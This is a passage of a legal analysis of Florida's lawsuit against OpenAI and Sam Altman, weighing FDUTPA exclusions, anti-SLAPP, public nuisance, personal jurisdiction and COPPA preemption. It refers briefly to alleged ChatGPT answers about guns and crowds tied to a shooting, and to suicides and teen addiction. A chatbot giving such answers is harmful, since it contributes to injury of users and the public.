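The most important exclusion is for "a claim for personal injury or death". It prevents the state from using Counts I to III to recover damages for the shooting or the suicides. OpenAI may argue that it also keeps those events out of the FDUTPA counts altogether, but that reading is too broad. A demand for civil penalties over a deceptive statement about safety is not a claim for personal injury, even if an injury helps prove the statement was false. Count I is a closer case, because the state relies partly on physical harm to show that OpenAI's practices were unfair.

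Even without this exclusion, consumer damages under FDUTPA would be small. In *Rollins v. Heller* (1984), a couple sued an alarm company after their alarm failed during a burglary. The Third District held that they could recover the difference in value between the alarm they were promised and the one they got, but not the value of the stolen property. A ChatGPT subscriber could similarly seek part of the subscription price. Most users pay nothing, although the state argues that they pay with their data. Nearly all the money at stake is therefore in the civil penalties, which do not depend on this calculation.

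FDUTPA also excludes conduct that federal or state law requires or "specifically" permits. To use this exclusion, OpenAI would need to identify a law that authorizes what it did. A lack of rules on chatbot testing does not specifically permit a company to release a chatbot after a week of testing. The exclusion is more plausible against Count IV because COPPA sets detailed rules on children's data, but it would not protect OpenAI if the company broke those rules.

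FDUTPA also excludes publishers and others who disseminate information on behalf of someone else without actual knowledge that it violates the act. OpenAI could invoke this exclusion for answers that quote web pages. It would face the same objection as under Section 230, that ChatGPT composes most of its answers itself. It would also face the objection that OpenAI does not publish those answers on behalf of website owners. The exclusion would not cover OpenAI's advertising.

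### Florida's anti-SLAPP statute

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a suit meant to punish someone for speaking. Florida's anti-SLAPP statute, section 768.295, bars private people and government bodies from bringing a suit that is "without merit" and filed primarily because the defendant exercised certain free speech rights. The statute defines government bodies to include the state's executive branch, so Uthmeier's office is not exempt.

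The definition of protected speech covers less than the First Amendment does. It includes statements to a government body about an issue the body is considering, and statements in or connected with a play, film, broadcast, book, magazine article, news report or "other similar work". A private answer to one user does not closely resemble any of these. OpenAI could argue that a generated story or essay is a similar work, but the answers about guns and crowds are harder to describe that way.

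A more basic obstacle is that the speech must also be "protected under applicable law". ChatGPT's answers cannot meet that definition if the judge has already held that the First Amendment does not protect them. Misleading advertising cannot meet it either, because the First Amendment does not protect it. Altman's testimony to lawmakers would qualify, but the state has not sued over it. Any count that survives OpenAI's other arguments also presumably has some merit.

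The statute's procedure may still be useful. It entitles a defendant to a prompt ruling, and in March 2025 the Florida Supreme Court changed its appellate rules to allow an immediate appeal when a judge denies an anti-SLAPP motion. OpenAI has few other ways to get an early appeal. Because a ruling under the statute depends on whether the suit has merit, OpenAI could try to use such an appeal to raise its Section 230 and First Amendment defenses in the Sixth District.

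That strategy is risky because the statute awards attorney's fees to whichever side wins the motion. OpenAI can easily afford the fees, but a judge might see a weak motion as an attempt to delay the case.

### Public nuisance

The state cites section 823.01, which refers to nuisances that annoy the community, injure its health or corrupt public morals. That language could cover almost anything, and the Florida Supreme Court has interpreted it broadly. In *Orlando Sports Stadium v. State* (1972), the court let prosecutors bring a nuisance suit over rock concerts where young people allegedly used and sold drugs. The stadium's owner had allowed the concerts to continue but had not sold the drugs.

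*Penelas* is the main Florida authority on the other side. Miami-Dade asked the court to declare the gun industry's methods a nuisance and order it to redesign its weapons. The Third District saw this as an attempt to regulate guns through a judge and said regulation was the legislature's job. OpenAI could raise the same objection to Florida's demands, especially its request for independent guardrails on every new model. The state would respond that the legislature took control of gun regulation away from counties but expressly authorizes the attorney general to sue over nuisances.

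Courts elsewhere disagree about whether a lawful product can be a public nuisance. The Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021. It reasoned that nuisance law does not cover the sale of lawful products, and that the company had no control over its drugs after selling them. Rhode Island's highest court rejected a similar claim against makers of lead paint in 2008. But a California appeals court upheld a nuisance verdict over lead paint in 2017, and New Mexico's nuisance order against Meta shows that the theory can succeed against a technology company.

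Walgreens paid Florida $683 million in 2022 to settle an opioid suit that included a nuisance claim. The case settled before a verdict, so it set no precedent on the nuisance theory.

The objection that a seller no longer controls its product after the sale is much weaker for OpenAI than for a company that sells pills or guns. ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI operates or rents, and OpenAI can change how ChatGPT behaves at any time. OpenAI's better argument is that a public nuisance must interfere with a right that the community shares, such as the use of a road or clean water. A teenager's addiction and the harm a user suffers from bad advice are private injuries, however many people suffer them. The state describes the shared right as "public health, safety, and peace", a definition that would make nearly every dangerous product a nuisance.

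Success on this point would defeat only Count X, but the request to halt model development depends mostly on that count.

### Altman's personal liability

Altman lives in California, so he can argue that a Florida court lacks personal jurisdiction over him. Under *Venetian Salami v. Parthenais* (1989), the state must show that his conduct falls within Florida's long-arm statute and that he has enough contact with Florida to satisfy the Constitution. If Altman disputes the state's account in a sworn statement, the state must then produce evidence. He loses the objection if he doesn't raise it at the start.

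Altman's best precedent is *Doe v. Thompson* (1993). A woman sexually assaulted at a 7-Eleven store in Florida sued the chain's chief executive, who worked in Texas, over poor security. The Florida Supreme Court held that decisions an executive makes outside the state, purely as part of his job, do not give Florida's courts personal jurisdiction over him. The main allegation against Altman, that he overruled safety staff at a company based in San Francisco, is very similar.

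The court in *Thompson* allowed an exception for executives who commit fraud or other intentional misconduct. Uthmeier's lawyers allege that Altman told OpenAI's board in December 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4 when it had not. They also allege that he said the company's lawyers thought a later model needed no safety review, and the general counsel wrote that he was "confused where sam got that impression". But both allegations are about misleading colleagues, not people in Florida. The exception is also harder to invoke because the state left Altman out of Count IX, its only fraud count.

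Altman's public statements give the state a better argument. The Florida Supreme Court held in *Internet Solutions v. Marshall* (2010) that a person outside Florida can commit a tort there by posting defamatory material that someone in Florida reads. If Altman personally deceived Florida consumers about ChatGPT, similar reasoning could support jurisdiction over him on Count III. But his best-known promotional line, about Ph.D.-level experts, is probably puffery.

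OpenAI itself has little chance of defeating the suit on this ground because it does business with millions of people in Florida. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI also argued that British Columbia's interest in the shooting "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state", according to Weichel. That argument was about which court was most convenient, a different legal question, but Florida could use much the same reasoning against OpenAI in a case about a shooting in Tallahassee.

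If the court has jurisdiction over Altman, the state still has to connect him to each violation. A corporate officer in Florida is liable for wrongs he personally takes part in, but not merely because he runs the company. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), the Fifth District applied this rule to FDUTPA and required direct participation in the improper dealings. Federal courts use a looser test in cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission, where an executive is liable if he had some knowledge of a deceptive practice and either took part in it or had authority to control it. The state seems to have written its complaint to meet both tests, alleging that Altman "actively and personally participated" and that he "controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the conduct.

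Altman's alleged decision to cut short the testing of GPT-4o is direct participation, so Counts V and VI are plausible against him if the launch harmed someone in Florida. The state has much less evidence against him on Count IV because it does not describe any decision he made about children's data. He has a separate defense to Counts VII and VIII because strict liability applies to businesses that make or distribute a product, and an executive does neither in his own name.

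A federal judge may consider some of these questions first. Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* also names Altman, and the federal court in Tallahassee would apply the same Florida statute to him.

### Federal preemption

COPPA bars states from imposing liability for online services' activities that is "inconsistent with the treatment of those activities" under the federal law. OpenAI can still use this clause against Count IV in Highlands County, because Cannon rejected only complete preemption when she sent the case back.

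The leading decision, *Jones v. Google* (2023), is unfavorable to OpenAI. Parents sued under state law over YouTube's tracking of children, and the Ninth Circuit held that COPPA does not block state claims over conduct that the federal rules also forbid. A state law is not inconsistent with COPPA merely because it adds a remedy. A Florida judge is free to disagree, but COPPA's preemption clause is easier to read that way than as a ban on every state claim.

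OpenAI's best response is that Congress already decided how state attorneys general should enforce COPPA. They must sue in federal court and normally notify the Federal Trade Commission first, and the commission can then join the case. Florida has avoided those steps and also wants its own penalties. The argument is reasonable, though *Jones* suggests that courts will not treat the federal procedure as exclusive.

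The defense would become much stronger if the state tried to avoid COPPA's actual-knowledge requirement. A ruling that OpenAI was liable because it should have known a user was a child would create the inconsistency Congress prohibited. In practice, the defense holds Count IV to the federal standard.

Congress could also give OpenAI a new defense. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework for AI legislation that would stop states from holding developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models". Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, notes that states would keep their power to enforce consumer protection and child safety laws. Congress had not enacted this proposal when Tran wrote in April, and a Florida judge cannot apply it until Congress does. An earlier executive order planned challenges to state AI laws, but a president cannot override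 Florida's tort law by announcing a policy.

If Congress passed that rule as proposed, it would help OpenAI most with the claims over the Florida State University shooting, because murder is plainly an unlawful use by a third party. It would help little with the claims about suicide, addiction, advertising or children's data. Tran points out that a chatbot's output depends on both its design and the user's input, so the two sides would argue over whether a claim concerned the developer's product or the user's conduct. She expects broad duties, such as continuous monitoring of users, to be the most vulnerable, and the theory that OpenAI should have alerted someone about Ikner depends on a duty of that kind.

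A new law could apply to a suit already in progress. The 2005 law that protected gun makers from liability for their customers' crimes required courts to dismiss pending cases as well as future ones. Whether Florida's shooting claims survived a new law would depend on whether Congress included similar language in it.
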